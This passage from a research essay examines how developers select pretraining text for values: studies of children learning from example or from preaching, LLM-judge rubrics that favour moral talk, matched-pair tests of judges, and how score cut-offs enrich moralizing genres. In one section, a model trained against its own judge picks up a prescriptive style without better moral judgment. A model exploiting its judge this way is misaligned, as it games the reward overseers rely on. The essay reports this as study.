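where β is the true effect of the parent's action. V measures how much children's generosity changes for other reasons, such as new friends or a new school, and U is random variation in what parents do. The parent's reaction to such a change is π₁ if it happens in this child and π₂ if it happens in a sibling. If parents ease off when a child is learning generosity elsewhere, π₁ is negative and the estimate comes out too low.

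Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues think that kind of reaction is more plausible than its opposite. Under their preferred assumptions, talking to children about giving raises the chance that the children will give by at least 13 percentage points. They found no effect of parents' own giving, except among girls who were not African American.

This is nearly the opposite of Bryan's result, possibly because children seldom see their parents give, whereas the adult in Bryan's study gave in front of the children. The talk at home may also have been unlike preaching. The main measure was whether parents talked about giving, so a parent who explained where last month's donation went would count as much as one who lectured. The result is therefore good evidence that words can matter, but we can't learn much from it about which words do.

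Other studies of families leave the question open. Steinberg and Wilhelm report that 71% of adults whose parents currently gave to charity were donors themselves, against 47% of those whose parents did not. The gap was 9 points after controlling for income, wealth, education, religion and other characteristics. Their comparison doesn't separate the parents' example from anything they said. *Learned Generosity?* studied nearly 150 children aged three to five and their parents. It proposed that children want to copy the norm their parents set, but found no correlation between how much parents and their children shared.

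### Stories with and without a moral

Experiments with stories are the closest match for a developer, since a model reads about conduct rather than watching it. "Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?" (2014), by Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues, tested several well-known stories on children aged three to seven. The children had the chance to peek at a toy after an adult told them not to. They then heard a story, and the adult asked whether they had peeked. Children were more truthful after hearing the legend of the young George Washington, who admits to cutting down a cherry tree and earns his father's praise. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, had no such effect. The Washington legend also stopped working when the researchers rewrote it to stress the bad consequences of lying.

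So showing honesty turn out well worked, but showing dishonesty turn out badly didn't. The legend also praises honesty openly, though, so Lee and colleagues didn't compare showing good conduct with stating values. Wu and Piper cite Dunk and Mar (2025) for the claim that stories that imply a value may persuade better than explicit instruction. But persuading a reader isn't the same as changing what she does when she has something to lose.

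### From children to language models

The children in Bryan's study had to decide whether to give up their own prizes, whereas a model in pretraining has nothing to give up and nobody to please. Children are also more selective than a model about whom they imitate. Drawing on social learning theory, Steinberg and Wilhelm suggest that children more readily copy adults they are closely and warmly attached to. Empathy can appear between the ages of one and two, so an adult who describes a homeless man's feelings is talking to a child who already has some concern for others. A model has no such concern when pretraining begins. By midtraining it has read a great deal about what people feel and why, so the comparison with children may fit better then, but that is a guess.

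Bryan's children saw an adult hand over certificates, whereas a model gets both the sermon and Marta's story as text. The strong effect of example in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence about which of the two passages a model would learn more from.

The way pretraining works gives a separate reason to expect that showing good conduct helps. To predict the end of Marta's story, a model has to anticipate what a careful clerk does when she finds that she has overcharged a school, while for the sermon it has to anticipate what preachers say about honesty. If practice at prediction carries over to conduct, the story gives more relevant practice. But the model might learn how clerks like Marta behave in stories without behaving that way when it does somebody's accounts.

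The model would also have to pick up a value that nobody states. Wu and Piper found that leading chat models can do something like this when asked. Given plot summaries, the models wrote morals close in meaning to those people wrote. Human judges preferred the models' morals, though these kept to a narrower set of widely shared values. Writing a story's moral is a much easier test than acting on it.

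Twain's chapter would give a model practice at predicting both the lie that protects Jim and Huck's shame at having told it. The research on children doesn't show which would shape the model's behavior more, so developers have to find out by training models.

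## What value rubrics reward

Developers need a value rubric to identify pages like Marta's before they can find out what a model learns from them. Suppose a developer is choosing between three short rubrics.

- Promotion rubric: "Does this document promote good values? Score it from 0 (not at all) to 5 (strongly)."
- Reflection rubric: "Does this document contain ethical reflection? Score it from 0 (none) to 5 (a great deal)."
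- Conduct rubric: "What do the people in this document do when acting well costs them something, and how does the text treat it? Score it from 0 (nobody acts well at a cost) to 5 (somebody accepts a serious cost to act well, and the text takes that seriously)."

The table applies the rubrics to the six numbered passages about the bus stop. The scores are illustrative and come from reading each rubric literally, not from running a judge. Another reader might change several of them by a point.

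| Passage | Promotion | Reflection | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dan thinks of his duty and drives the old man home | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Dan drives the old man home | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Sermon on passing by a stranger | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4. Bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Dan says the old man will be stuck all night and drives him home | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Councillor Hale praises compassion and drives past | 3 | 2 | Unclear |

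A developer with room for only two passages would keep the sermon and Passage 1 if she used the promotion or the reflection rubric. She would drop the two passages in which Dan stops for the old man without mentioning duty. Under the conduct rubric, she would drop the sermon and choose two of the three passages about Dan.

Dan does the same thing in Passages 1 and 2, but Passage 1 scores twice as high for promotion. A judge could reasonably score them this way, because promoting something usually means speaking up for it, and the sermon does that more openly than a description of Dan clearing his passenger seat.

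The conduct rubric has problems too. It gives the timetable a 0, so a developer who took a low score as a sign of bad values would discard timetables. It also combines a character's conduct and the author's attitude toward it into one score. Hale behaves badly and the author disapproves, but the rubric doesn't specify which should count. The rubric also fails to distinguish Passage 5 from Passage 2, because it gives no credit for Dan's reason.

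### Why a judge may lean towards moral talk

A judge may also prefer moral discourse when the rubric's wording doesn't call for it. At least four hypotheses could explain this, but there seems to be no published study that scores documents for values while keeping the conduct the same and varying the moral comment.

Judges may score stated values higher because they are easier to cite as evidence. A judge can justify a high score for the sermon by quoting "each of us has a duty to stop". To justify one for Passage 2, it has to quote a man moving some tools and explain why that was kind. This hypothesis is plausible because QuRating gave high ratings to pages merely about schools, and Liga and colleagues found internal features that respond to the word "morally".

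A judge has to infer values from conduct. To credit Marta with honesty, it must work out what her new invoice meant for the school and for her employer, and it can get either wrong. The small model that copies the judge's scoring across the whole corpus may find this inference even harder, and it could match many of the scores by learning which words tend to come with high ones.

If a pipeline shows the judge only the first part of each page, a story can lose its ending. Marta's might stop where she finds that only thirty-six boxes had been sent, so the judge would see that a clerk has noticed an overcharge but not whether she does anything about it. A sermon cut at the same point would still be recognizable as moral teaching. Nobody seems to have measured how much losing the ending changes scores for values.

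Ordinary decency may also look neutral to a judge. People correct their own mistakes and return phone calls all the time, so a judge looking for something remarkable may overlook these acts. At least one published prompt comes close to instructing its model to overlook them.

### What published prompts give credit for

For their pretraining experiments, Minder and colleagues had a language model read web documents and write short moral reflections on them. The model did not score the documents, but its prompt is one of the few published sets of instructions for finding values in web text. The model first looks for themes such as violence, exploitation, deception, discrimination and abuse of power. It then checks whether the text endorses or teaches the harm or only depicts or reports it, and lists the articles of a written constitution that apply. If it finds none of these themes, it writes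 one very short sentence saying that nothing is at stake. The prompt gives recipes, product listings and hobby discussions as typical examples of documents without these themes.

All the themes in the scan are harms, but most of the constitution's articles describe what affirms a value as well as what violates it. For example, the article on factual accuracy counts correcting errors as an affirmation. By that standard, the man on the home-repair forum who went back to change 10 mm to 8 mm showed a value the constitution names. But a model following the prompt would probably classify his thread as a hobby discussion and write that nothing was at stake.

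When Minder and colleagues were choosing which model should write the reflections, they had a second model check samples. It had to reject any reflection that cited no article when the text contained a relevant harm. For unproblematic texts, a brief remark that all was well was the correct answer. The check therefore penalized reflections that overlooked a slur but not those that overlooked a kindness.

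This prompt doesn't favor sermons, since most sermons contain no harm either. The accompanying guidelines also get several things right. They tell the model to consider what a passage implies, so it may treat an article on industrial farming as relevant to animal welfare even if the article never mentions the subject. They distinguish fiction that portrays wrongdoing from fiction that glorifies it. They also warn against a moralizing tone, though only in the model's own reflections, not in the documents. Whatever effect the reflections had on the models trained on them, a developer who reused the prompt to look for good conduct would miss a lot of it.

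The moral prompt in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria for raters: moral soundness, coherent reasoning, alignment with widely shared values, and depth of understanding, meaning recognition of trade-offs. The example item describes a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again, and the decision to be rated is "I refuse to kill the enemy combatant." The item gives no justification for reasoning and depth to be judged on, so a rater must either mark the decision down or supply the reasoning herself. Dan's lift in Passage 2 would earn credit for soundness and shared values but little for reasoning or depth. In Passage 1, the mention of duty at least looks like a justification.

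Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 25 moral items with this prompt on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores (1 is perfect) was 0.89 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 10 and 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 100. People and models had the same instructions, so this shows that they applied the criteria in much the same way, not that the criteria pick out good conduct. Agreement may be lower on whole web pages. On summaries of news articles, the human panel's ratings remained consistent (0.93), but the models disagreed with one another much more (0.57).

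Rubrics for moral reasoning instead list what matters in each case. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion checks one feature of an answer and carries a weight from −3 to +3. About 39% check whether the answer identifies a relevant consideration, and 24% whether it explains how the considerations bear on one another. The rest concern whether the answer is clear, useful and free of harmful advice. A separate set of 150 scenarios tests reasoning within named ethical theories.

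The researchers also asked experts to write good answers that reached opposite conclusions on the same 30 cases. The two sets of answers scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria don't seem to favor a particular verdict. On criteria of this kind, Passage 5 would score higher than Passage 1, because in Passage 5 Dan mentions the last bus and the night ahead. Passage 2 would score close to zero, because the criteria assess an answer to a dilemma and in Passage 2 Dan simply gives the man a lift.

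Even with criteria this specific, scores depend on the wording. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by the philosophers Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, paired criteria written by the benchmark's experts with model-written criteria that made the same or a closely related moral point. When an LLM judge applied both to the same answers, the answers met the experts' versions less often. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the expert rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those rubrics to follow the rule, the models' scores for the same answers rose by an average of 18.4 points.

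They conclude that models reason better about morality than the benchmark suggested. That may be right, but more general criteria are also easier to meet, so a higher score doesn't show that the new wording is more accurate. Either way, rewording a rubric will probably change which documents score well, even when the developer thinks she is asking for the same thing.

### Rewarding a model for good moral arguments

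A judge's small preferences can have large effects on a model trained to satisfy it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether rewarding good arguments improves moral judgment by training a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to write moral arguments and judge them itself.

The researchers took dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model wrote the two competing duties in each dilemma as logical statements, and a solver checked that either duty could be fulfilled but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The researchers combined each of the 156 with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

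For every prompt the model wrote eight answers. It then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders, using 15 criteria of argument quality. These included whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the argument persuades its audience and whether it deals with likely objections. The instructions told the judge not to be influenced by length or by style beyond what the criteria required. If its choice changed when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. A relative of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties turned the results into a strength *s* for each answer, and the training signal was

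r_i = s_i − λ × (length of answer i, in standard deviations from the group's mean)

A_i = r_i − (average r of the other seven answers).

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The model wrote out its thinking before each answer, but the training signal applied only to the visible answer.

The judge did reasonably well when checked against people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of short arguments. When it chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were shown, its choice matched the human one 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% when people's preference was strongest.

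On the second of its two passes through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" much more often. The increase was about one standard deviation, but only about a quarter of one after adjusting for longer answers. The model also used "because", "though" and "even if" less and "thus" more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this a prescriptive register. The shift appeared under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary became less common even when the prompt asked for a Kantian answer, so the model was not adopting a particular ethical theory. "May" and "might" also became more common, so the answers did not become more dogmatic in every respect.

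To find out where the register came from, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the eight answers to each prompt. Answers with more words like "must" and "should" tended to get higher rewards, and no other feature of style was more strongly linked to reward. When they trained another copy on dilemmas that a model had invented, most of the same changes appeared at nearly full strength, so nineteenth-century prose was not the cause. The judge is the most likely source, but not every change matched its preferences. Bullet points became more common even though answers with them tended to get slightly lower rewards. The researchers never trained against a fixed judge, so they can't say whether the register depends on a model judging itself.

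They then tested the model on material it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy: sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

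The model became more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, but its moral judgment did not improve. On posts asking for advice about a conflict, it still took the narrator's side about as often when the other party told the story. It accepted the user's framing somewhat more often and got slightly worse at interpreting fables. The model itself scored the answers for hedging and framing. Scores from a larger judge model not used in training showed both changes in the same direction, but they also showed accepted framing in more than half of the answers, so the absolute levels are unreliable.

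De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest available premise, the one in the user's question. They haven't tested this explanation. They trained one small model, once per configuration, though two variants of the training also made it more consistent without improving its judgment.

Selecting web pages exploits a judge's bias less than this training did, because a developer can only choose among existing pages, while the model in the experiment could write whatever its judge scored highly. But the web has many pages full of "must" and "should", so a judge with a similar bias would still have many to select. The experiment's judge had agreed well with people on ordinary arguments, which gave little warning of what the training would amplify. A developer who validates a value judge only by its average agreement with human raters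 could miss a similar problem.

### A rubric with separate fields

If one score mixes moral talk with conduct, a developer can ask for a separate score for each. The rubric below has five fields, which the judge completes in order.

1. Conduct shown. Find the points where somebody notices, decides or does something that matters to someone else. Say who it was, what they did and what it cost them, and copy out the words that show it. Rate the conduct good, bad or mixed, or write "none".
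2. The text's attitude. Does the text as a whole approve of that conduct, disapprove of it or leave the question open? Say how you can tell, for example from a comment, the outcome or what the author puts next to it.
3. Reasons given. Copy out any fact about what would happen to somebody, or what somebody has a claim to, that a person in the text offers as a reason. A verdict such as "it was wrong" doesn't count.
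4. Ethical subject matter. Is the text about ethics mainly, partly or not at all?
5. Exhortation. Does the author urge the reader to live or act in a certain way, mainly, partly or not at all? Ignore what characters urge on one another.

The six passages then look quite different from one another.

| Passage | Conduct | Attitude | Reasons | Ethical subject | Exhortation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
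| 1. Dan's duty | Good | Open | Verdict only | Partly | No |
| 2. Dan's lift | Good | Open | None | No | No |
| 3. Sermon | None | – | Verdict only | Mainly | Mainly |
| 4. Timetable | None | – | None | No | No |
| 5. Dan's remark | Good | Open | He will be stuck all night | No | No |
| 6. Hale | Bad | Disapproves | None | Partly | No |

The question about conduct comes first so that the judge looks for conduct before assessing whether the text has a moral tone. The request for a quotation is meant to offset the advantage of sermons, which are easy to quote. Both choices rest on guesses about how judges behave, which a developer should test. "None" is a separate answer from "bad" so that a text with no conduct in it, such as a timetable, doesn't lose points.

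A developer can now decide explicitly what to select. She might raise the weight of pages that show good conduct, and of pages like Passage 6 that show bad conduct and make clear what is wrong with it. She might also add a little weight for pages that give reasons. Ethical subject matter and exhortation needn't affect the score, but she should still record them to see whether moralizing text makes up a larger share of her selection than of the corpus. A small model should be able to learn five labels, since Idahl and colleagues trained theirs to predict 18.

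### Testing a judge with matched pairs

A developer can test what a judge responds to by giving it pairs of texts that differ only in conduct or only in moral commentary. This pair differs in conduct.

> The cashier gave Ruth change for a twenty, but she had paid with a ten. She went back in and put the extra ten on the counter.

> The cashier gave Ruth change for a twenty, but she had paid with a ten. She counted it again in the car and drove home.

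The developer then makes a second copy of each and adds the sentence "Honesty is a duty, even in small things." Call the score R when Ruth returns the money and K when she counts it and keeps it, with a subscript 1 if the comment is there and 0 if it isn't. Two averages summarize the result:

effect of conduct = ½[(R₀ − K₀) + (R₁ − K₁)]

effect of comment = ½[(R₁ − R₀) + (K₁ − K₀)].

Suppose a judge using the promotion rubric gives the invented scores R₀ = 2, R₁ = 4, K₀ = 1 and K₁ = 3. The effect of conduct is 1 and the effect of the comment is 2, so the judge rates the text in which Ruth keeps the money and the author praises honesty above the text in which she returns it without comment.

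The comment can legitimately affect the ratings. In the version in which Ruth drives home, it reads as a reproach, which changes the text's attitude. Separate fields make this easier to handle. The comment should change the answers for ethical subject matter and exhortation, and may change the answer for attitude, but the answer for conduct should stay the same. If the conduct rating improves when the author praises honesty, the judge is rating the comment instead of Ruth's actions.

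The test needs a control for length, because LLM judges often prefer longer texts, and the Gemma judge did so before the researchers added their length penalty. The developer should try a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about the shop's opening hours. A version in which the change was correct and Ruth just counts it would show whether the judge rewards honesty or only penalizes keeping the money. To test the hypothesis about excerpts, the developer can place each pair in a longer story and cut the story at different points.

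If the judge compares texts two at a time, it should see each pair in both orders. When people had little preference between two arguments, swapping their order changed the small Gemma judge's choice 35% of the time and a larger one's 17% of the time. Since matched texts differ by only a sentence, many comparisons may be this close.

A developer can't learn much about how a judge treats loyalty or courage from one story about change, so she needs many sets that cover several virtues and kinds of text, including memos and forum posts. She should also run them on the small model that will score the corpus, because even if the judge bases its scores on conduct, the small model may have learned from those scores to favor words like "duty".

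### Where the separate fields would still fail

The judge needs the source of a line like the one about moving the fish to fill in the attitude field correctly. Including the web address would help, but people copy jokes to other sites without saying where they came from. The rubric should therefore allow "can't tell", and the developer will have to decide what to do with pages marked that way.

Small models may struggle with implied meaning in general. Before its training on arguments, the Gemma model picked the right moral of a fable from five options only 56.5% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. A small model trained to copy a better judge's ratings has a different task, so it might do better or worse.

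Long texts are hard to score on the conduct field. A novel contains hundreds of choices, and a judge that adds up the good ones will favor long books. *MOREBENCH* has a similar problem because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so one version of its score corrects for length. With a novel, such a correction could give too little weight to the decision that matters most to the story. Scoring by chapter is no better. In *Huckleberry Finn*, the chapter with the slave hunters would score well and the chapters about Jim's imprisonment badly, but Twain's view of Huck's behavior becomes clear only over the whole book.

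Careful readers will also disagree about implied values, as Bennett and Clarke did about Huck's sympathy for Jim. A developer can use several judge models and give less weight to pages they rate differently, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove their ratings are right.

The matched pairs don't help here, because hardly anyone doubts that returning the money is honest. A judge that passes the test could still rate the inquisitor's conduct as good if it shares his view of heresy. The developer therefore has to write down what she counts as good conduct, as Minder and colleagues did in a constitution of 35 articles. Their constitution condemns torture, so it would deal with the inquisitor, but it is less help with a doctor who hides a bad prognosis from a frightened patient, where honesty and compassion conflict. Their guidelines tell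 the annotating model to note such a conflict without resolving it. A judge filling in the conduct field could likewise answer "mixed", but the developer would still have to choose how often such pages should appear in the training data.

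## How selecting by score multiplies moralizing text

A developer can measure how strongly a judge's scores favor moral talk by testing it on matched pairs. How much that preference changes the training data depends on how she uses the scores, and a cut-off can turn a modest preference into a large change in the mix.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 contain moral discourse, 100,000 show good conduct without moral words, and 890,000 do neither. Real documents overlap, but the example keeps the three kinds separate. Within each kind, the judge's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 2 for moral discourse, 0.5 for good conduct and 0 for the rest, so on average the judge scores good conduct higher than the rest but lower than moral discourse.

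The developer keeps every document that scores above 2.5. If a kind has an average of μ, the proportion of it that passes is P(Z > 2.5 − μ), where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To compare the kinds, she can compute

enrichment = share of the selection ÷ share of the corpus.

| Kind | Documents | Proportion passing | Kept | Share of selection | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
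| Moral discourse | 10,000 | 30.9% | 3,085 | 28% | 28 |
| Good conduct, no moral words | 100,000 | 2.3% | 2,275 | 21% | 2.1 |
| Neither | 890,000 | 0.6% | 5,527 | 51% | 0.6 |

The selection has about 10,900 documents. More than a quarter are moral discourse, up from 1% before selection, while the share that shows good conduct has only doubled. With a cut-off of 1.5, the developer keeps about 82,200 documents, of which 8% are moral discourse and 19% show good conduct.

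The gap between the average scores matters most. If moral discourse averaged 0.5, like good conduct, it would make up 2.8% of the documents scoring above 2.5. A stricter cut-off magnifies the effect of the gap, because the far end of a bell curve thins out quickly. At a cut-off of 1.5, a document of moral discourse is 4.4 times as likely to pass as one showing good conduct, and at 2.5 it is 13.6 times as likely. At 3.5, two thirds of the roughly 1,000 documents kept are moral discourse.

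A kind of text can't be enriched by a factor of more than 1 divided by its original share of the corpus, so only rare text can be multiplied 28 times. If moral discourse made up 10% of the corpus, with the extra documents replacing some that neither discuss morality nor show good values, its enrichment above a score of 2.5 would be only 8, but it would fill 81% of the selection. Rare text is also easy to miss before selection. A developer who reads a hundred random pages of her corpus would see about one piece of moral discourse and might not think about it again.

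Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and results at the strictest cut-offs depend most on that assumption. Those cut-offs are also stricter than most used in pretraining research. In *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues kept nearly 12% of their corpus, which is closer to the looser cut-off in the example. The stricter one is closer to what a developer might use to pick a small set for midtraining.

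Counting documents can also understate the effect, since a model trains on tokens. If pages of moral discourse were three times as long as other pages and made up 28% of the documents, they would contain 54% of the tokens.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes a similar effect on another rare kind of text, the benchmark questions developers use to test models. The researchers hid 35 documents of these questions in a large corpus and tracked how four quality classifiers ranked them. They concluded that one widely used classifier, from the DataComp-LM project (DCLM), would increase the share of leaked test questions in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, perhaps because exam questions look educational. The researchers' own classifier, trained on judgments of general quality such as accuracy and clarity, did not noticeably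 push them up the ranking. A developer's choice of quality criteria can therefore determine which rare texts become more common in the training data, even ones she never considered.

### Which genres are likely to gain

Selecting web text by a score based on something like the promotion rubric would probably most increase the share of sermons, self-help pages, codes of conduct, opinion columns and school essays, though this is a hypothesis. Sermons and self-help pages tell the reader how to live. A company's code of conduct may mention integrity and respect repeatedly, regardless of how the company behaves. Columnists regularly pass judgment, and a school essay on honesty will probably praise it more than once.

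Some of these pages might pass a cut-off because of their form alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and found that FineWeb-Edu's filter would reverse its decision on about 7% of them. Length can also affect scores. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2025 paper on quality filtering, a classifier learned to rate short texts higher because its examples of good text happened to be short.

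No audit seems to have measured the genre mix of text filtered for values, but audits of other filters show how much they can change the mix unintentionally. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, then took the top-scoring 30 billion tokens under each of two quality filters, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's. DCLM's filter scores text by its resemblance to a reference set that is mostly conversations with GPT-4. The table gives some of the resulting shares, with enrichment in brackets.

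| Type of page | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) |
| Family, friends and community | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) |
| Editorials, essays, memoirs and similar | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |

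Neither filter scores text on morals, yet both increased the share of religious pages and of essays. FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the shares of stories and discussion threads, where a reader might expect to find people like Marta or the man who corrected his drilling advice, while DCLM's raised them. These categories are too broad to show how the filters affected sermons in particular. Religious pages include parish histories, and memoirs may show a good deal of conduct.

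Wettig, Lo and colleagues also trained models on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This mix alone gave 84% of the average gain on test tasks for FineWeb-Edu's filter and 35% for DCLM's. Anyone who tests a filter for values should train the same kind of comparison model, because a gain that seems to come from better values may come only from a larger share of essays.

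Language filters may favor religious pages before any quality filter runs. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that describe their owners and tested ten filters on another page from each site. In a simulation that kept the top-scoring tenth of pages, a filter for resemblance to Wikipedia kept 19% of the pages from sites about God and church. A filter that estimates only whether a page is in English kept 21% of them, along with 31% of the pages by people who call themselves missionaries. Low-scoring pages often listed product names and specifications, so continuous prose, such as sermons, probably has an advantage. Developers normally use a language filter to discard the worst pages rather than keep the top tenth, so its real effect would be smaller.

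*QuRating* offers some support for the point about strictness. When Wettig and colleagues applied their ratings to the same websites, the favored topics, occupations and regions gained far more from taking only the top-rated pages than from sampling at τ = 2.

### Who disappears from the data

A filter for values would probably also remove pages that score badly, and past harm filters give reason to check whom those pages are about. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping out harmful text, including banned-word lists and toxicity classifiers. Many of the recent reports describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

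They then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a database of 10.8 million people to find sentences that mention identifiable men and women. Word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The widest gap came from a word list that removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Many of the removed mentions were of pornographic actors, so some of the gap comes from the list removing what it was written to catch. Among minorities and people from formerly colonized countries, the same list removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

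Two filters that keep text resembling good text had the opposite effect, removing more mentions of men. The stricter one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter. The study counts only people with entries in the database, which has more men than women and more Westerners than others, so it provides little evidence about how the filters treat people who are not famous.

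The choice of words in a filter could harm the values shown in the text that remains. "Slave" was among the most frequent matches for another of the lists. A filter that drops every sentence with that word treats an abolitionist's memoir like a slave trader's letter, and removes mentions of the people who suffered along with those who helped them.

### What a developer can do when she selects

The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes choosing which documents to keep from choosing how much to take from each domain (a category such as a topic or type of site). A developer worried about sermons can change either choice or the score itself. The table shows several corrections applied to the invented corpus.

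| Method | Moral discourse | Good conduct, no moral words |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | 10% |
| Cut-off at 2.5 | 28% | 21% |
| Cut-off at 1.5 | 8% | 19% |
| Sampling by weight, τ = 1 | 7% | 15% |
| Sampling by weight, τ = 2 | 3% | 12% |
| Removing only scores below −1 | 1% | 11% |
| Comparing scores within each kind | 1% | 10% |
| Cut-off at 2.5, exhortation capped | 3% | 28% |

**Sampling by weight.** Under QuRating's rule, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the sample is small compared with the corpus, each kind's share is proportional to its number of documents times exp(μ/τ). At τ = 2, the weights are 10,000 × 2.72 for moral discourse, 100,000 × 1.28 for good conduct and 890,000 for the rest. Moral discourse no longer dominates the selection, but the developer also loses most of the good conduct she was looking for, and 85% of what she trains on is neither. Moral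 discourse is still enriched twice as much as good conduct.

She could also use the score only to throw out the worst pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* argues that quality filters work by removing bad text rather than by finding text that resembles the good examples. If that were true of values, a light filter might be enough. In the example, the light filter removes 15% of the corpus and barely changes the mix.

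With genre quotas, the developer fixes how many tokens to take from each genre, then fills each quota with that genre's highest-scoring pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues added quotas to FineWeb-Edu's filter and raised the average score on nine test tasks from 54.2% to 56.2%. On one test of common sense, the filter alone scored 56.0%, random selection scored 57.5%, and the filter with quotas scored 62.5%.

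To find good quotas, they trained 512 tiny models, each with 50 million parameters, on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would do best on each of two tests. The predicted mixtures were very different, one full of science and the other of hobbies and tutorials. A developer who cares about conduct has no test that takes similarly little compute, because models that small can't do the tasks where conduct would show, such as keeping someone's accounts. She would have to set the quotas largely by judgment.

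Genre labels are also imprecise. A sermon could be labeled a transcript, a blog post or an essay, and a limit on religious pages would reduce the share of theology and parish history too. Within each quota, the judge's preference still affects which pages are selected, so the blogs that get in may be the preachy ones.

**Comparing scores within a genre.** The developer replaces each score with s′ = (s − m) / d, where m and d are the average and standard deviation of its genre, and applies one cut-off to s′. If the genres' score curves have the same shape, every genre keeps its original share. The drawback is clearest when the genres match the three kinds of document exactly, as in the table, because documents that show good conduct then gain no share. On the real web, pages that show good conduct are scattered across genres, so she could still find the best of them in each. But she would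 treat an outstanding advertisement as equal to an outstanding memoir, even where memoirs are better on average.

If the judge scores conduct and exhortation separately, the developer can cap how much exhortation adds to a page's total. Suppose the cap lowers the average score for moral discourse from 2 to 0.5, because exhortation was the only reason it scored higher than good conduct. Moral discourse then falls to 3% of the selection and good conduct rises to 28%, the highest figure in the table.

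The cap works only as well as the judge's labels. "Check the board on bank holidays" urges the reader to do something, as does most safety advice, so the judge would have to distinguish practical instruction from moral appeal. Frederick Douglass's speech about what the Fourth of July means to a slave is also exhortation, and a strict cap would treat it like any other sermon. The developer could let a page keep its full score if it also scores well for giving reasons, but she would then depend on the judge to recognize a good reason.

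### When a larger share does no harm

Moral discourse can grow to 28% of a selection without making it worse than a random one. In the example, it mostly displaced timetables, product pages and the like, and the share of documents showing good conduct still doubled. The selection is worse than random text only if moral discourse teaches the model something unwanted, or if the timetables mattered more than they seem to. But the selection could still be improved if a sermon teaches the model less than the page that would have taken its place. In the table, leaving the strict cut-off uncapped lowers the share of documents showing good conduct by 7 percentage points.

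Some evidence suggests that opinionated text improves a model's abilities. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared small models trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, either of a single kind or of several kinds combined. Including opinion pieces improved overall benchmark results, while using discussion threads or spoken text in place of opinion, how-to pages and descriptions made them worse. Because benchmarks test ability rather than conduct, these results are a reason to be careful about discarding opinion columns, but they don't show that such columns make a model kinder.

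Moral discourse also includes the arguments Huck Finn lacked, which let a reader conclude that a whole society is wrong. A developer may well want more than 1% of such text. She is less likely to want thousands of near-identical pages urging honesty, but scoring pages one at a time gives each of them the same credit as the first.

The direct test would be to train one model on a selection that caps the share of moralizing text and another on an uncapped selection, then compare what they do when honesty is inconvenient. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence for or against a larger share comes from experiments in which researchers chose or wrote the documents themselves.

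## What models learn from text that states values

A sermon on honesty can improve a model's conduct only if the model later acts on what it learned from the sermon. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model to check her accounts, and the records show that she has overcharged a school. The sermon isn't in the prompt, so it can affect the model's response only through the parameters that training adjusted.

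Researchers use the terms "out-of-context learning" and "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model learns a statement in training and later acts on it without seeing it in the prompt. Following an instruction in the prompt is much easier, and chat models do it routinely.

### Acting on a statement from training

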